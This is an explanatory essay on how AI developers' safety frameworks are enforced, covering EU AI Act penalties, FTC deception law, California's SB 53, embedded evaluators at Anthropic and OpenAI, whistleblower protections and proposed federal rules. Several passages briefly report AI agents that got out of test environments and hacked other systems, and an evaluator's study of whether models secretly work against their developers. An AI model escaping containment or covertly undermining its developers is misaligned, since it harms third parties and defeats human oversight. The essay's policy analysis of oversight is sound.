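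The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

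Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's enforcement powers as a sequence that begins with requests for documents. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice". Dialogue may fix problems faster than a lawsuit would, but outsiders may never learn what a company got wrong.

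### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A developer that kept advertising a safety test it had stopped running would risk FTC action. The FTC would find it harder to act against a developer that openly withdrew the promise, because that developer would be telling customers the truth.

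One case suggests a limit to that freedom. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new terms to people who had signed up under the old ones. The FTC treated this as unfair, and the company settled in 2004. The agency could try a similar argument for businesses that signed long contracts with an AI company because of a safety promise. The argument would be harder to make for the general public, who gave the company nothing in return. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order instead of a fine, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

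### A developer deletes a test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether the new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. On March 1, 2028, the developer deletes that promise, and on March 20 it releases a model without the test.

| | What the developer must do | Could it face punishment for the deletion itself? |
|---|---|---|
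| California, New York and Illinois | Publish the new text and a justification by March 31 | No, if it publishes both |
| EU Code | Explain the change in a changelog, send the AI Office the full text by March 8 and keep its remaining tests up to the state of the art | Possibly, if the remaining tests are inadequate |
| FTC | Stop claiming that it runs the test | No, unless it misled customers |

Under the state laws, the public could use the model for 11 days before the justification is due. By the day of release, the developer must publish a separate report summarising its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. An attentive reader of that report might notice that the test was missing. The developer could also argue that omitting one test among dozens is not a material change and so requires no justification.

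If the developer reverses the order, skipping the test on March 20 and deleting the promise on April 1, it has failed to follow its own framework, and each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The model misses the same test in both cases, but the Illinois auditor would report the skipped test only in the second. In the first, the auditor would find only that the developer had published its justification on time.

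A waiting period would close much of this gap. If a change that weakened a commitment took effect only 90 days after publication, the developer would have had to run the test on any model it released before May 30. California could add such a rule without deciding which tests are worth running. An exception for tests that turn out to be dangerous or useless would let a company correct a mistake sooner.

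The EU handles both orders in much the same way. The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", whatever the developer promised in its own framework. If experts regard the deleted test as the best available, the developer still has to run it or an equally good one. But experts often disagree about which tests are best, and the developer judges first.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities have begun to act, mostly in response to accidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. If the suit relies on SB 53, a court may have to decide what counts as complying with a framework. But Bonta has other powers, including those he used to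 set conditions on OpenAI's conversion.

The FTC has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An administration could misuse this power against a company it dislikes, and Judge Lin had already found that this administration punished Anthropic for criticising it. Retaliation is a less likely explanation here because the inquiry also covers OpenAI.

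The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act may not apply to some of the most dangerous work until a company puts a model on the market.

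None of these actions appears to concern a company that weakened its framework. Unlike an accident, which harms people on a known date, deleting a sentence from a framework may do no harm for years.

### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can face a penalty for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. A cautious lawyer would, for example, replace "every six months" with "regularly". In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. Under SB 53, a company that missed a deadline in its framework could face a penalty for a similar lapse, and its own disclosure would be the evidence.

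Anthropic has, in effect, separated its enforceable promises from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu found that this wording follows the statute almost word for word.

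SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that it could cover both Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic can break the policy without failing to "comply with its own" framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk also applies to what Anthropic tells the public about the policy.

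The timing gives the objection some support, since Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the withdrawal, and it had already created a separate document for the law, so it had less reason to weaken the voluntary one for legal protection. Developers were also loosening their frameworks before any of these laws applied, and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

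Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code in 2025 is clearer evidence. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta cited "legal uncertainties" and said the Code went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it avoided a set of specific promises that Google and OpenAI made by signing.

The objection therefore applies mainly to laws that enforce whatever a company chooses to promise. Where the law sets a minimum, as the EU does for testing, a company gains little by leaving testing out of its framework. Some narrowing of promises may even help the public, because customers benefit more from five promises that a company keeps than from 50 that it treats as aspirations, provided the five include the ones that matter.

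### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A law against breaking promises is of little use if nobody outside a company can tell when it has broken a promise. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access".

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six people from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of those technical details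 because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Even METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

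OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The fourth, Apollo Research, will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo has published its terms in some detail:

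| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about certain models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Approved staff only, unless Apollo involves OpenAI |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
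| Response to redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unflattering.

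These terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

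Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a White House agreement on independent evaluations without mentioning the pledge. OpenAI delivered this narrower version about nine weeks after Altman made his promise on September 12. The first phase will look like a cautious start if later phases give evaluators access to staff and their messages; otherwise it will have been a quick concession.

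Outside reviewers can influence what a company publishes. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version and released both its original and updated reviews (METR (2026)). But readers could not check the conclusions of METR's October assessment because of Anthropic's redactions. Even if a reviewer can object to redactions, readers learn only that something is missing.

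Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep the evaluators they invited. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, so OpenAI could end the relationship by not arranging another. An evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it.

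The EU Code gives some outside evaluators firmer protection. A signatory must let an adequate number of them test its released models free of charge, and it may not retaliate when they publish, provided they follow certain rules. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rights do not include access to offices, staff or internal records.

### Staff who report problems

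Employees can often see a promise weakening before an evaluator does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or from signing contracts that prevent such reports. Staff may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

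An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, as DLA Piper notes. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue over violations of its AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

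These rules are better suited to accidents than to gradual erosion. In the example of the deleted test, the company broke no state law, so a safety researcher who objected would be protected only if she could show reasonable cause to believe that the deletion created a specific and substantial danger. An engineer outside the safety team has only California's general whistleblower law, which protects her if she reports a violation. Neither protection clearly covers someone who takes the story to a journalist, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements.

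Staff can also act together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask their own employers to stop alone, which made the letter easier to sign and fits the argument that a company gains little by stopping while its rivals continue. Amodei called for a slowdown about six weeks later. The letter may have encouraged him, but he also had his own reasons.

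### Rules for every developer

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would turn several voluntary practices into duties for all leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own delay that month was at least six weeks, or 42 days, so the rule would have required a longer wait than the company's own decision did.

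Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who supported Amodei's September call, has proposed a standards body. The state laws already require developers to describe how they use national and international standards, but few detailed standards exist, so the requirement means little. A body that wrote them could give auditors something to check companies against besides the companies' own promises. Its influence would depend on whether developers had to follow the standards and on who wrote them.

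David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace but 10% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales.

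One reply is to exempt small companies, as the state laws do by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The waiting period is harder to judge. If one developer is four months ahead and both must wait 90 days at the same point, the gap stays at four months. If only the first to reach that point must wait, the gap shrinks to about one month. A leading developer that supported the second version could hardly be accused of protecting its lead, although the shorter gap would also give it less time to be careful.

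Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, while another proposal, which DLA Piper describes, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

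Amodei's November plan gives the government a stronger role than the leaked bill did, so the criticism may have had some effect. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal law could therefore bind every developer in the country but stop California's attorney general from suing those that break their own safety frameworks.
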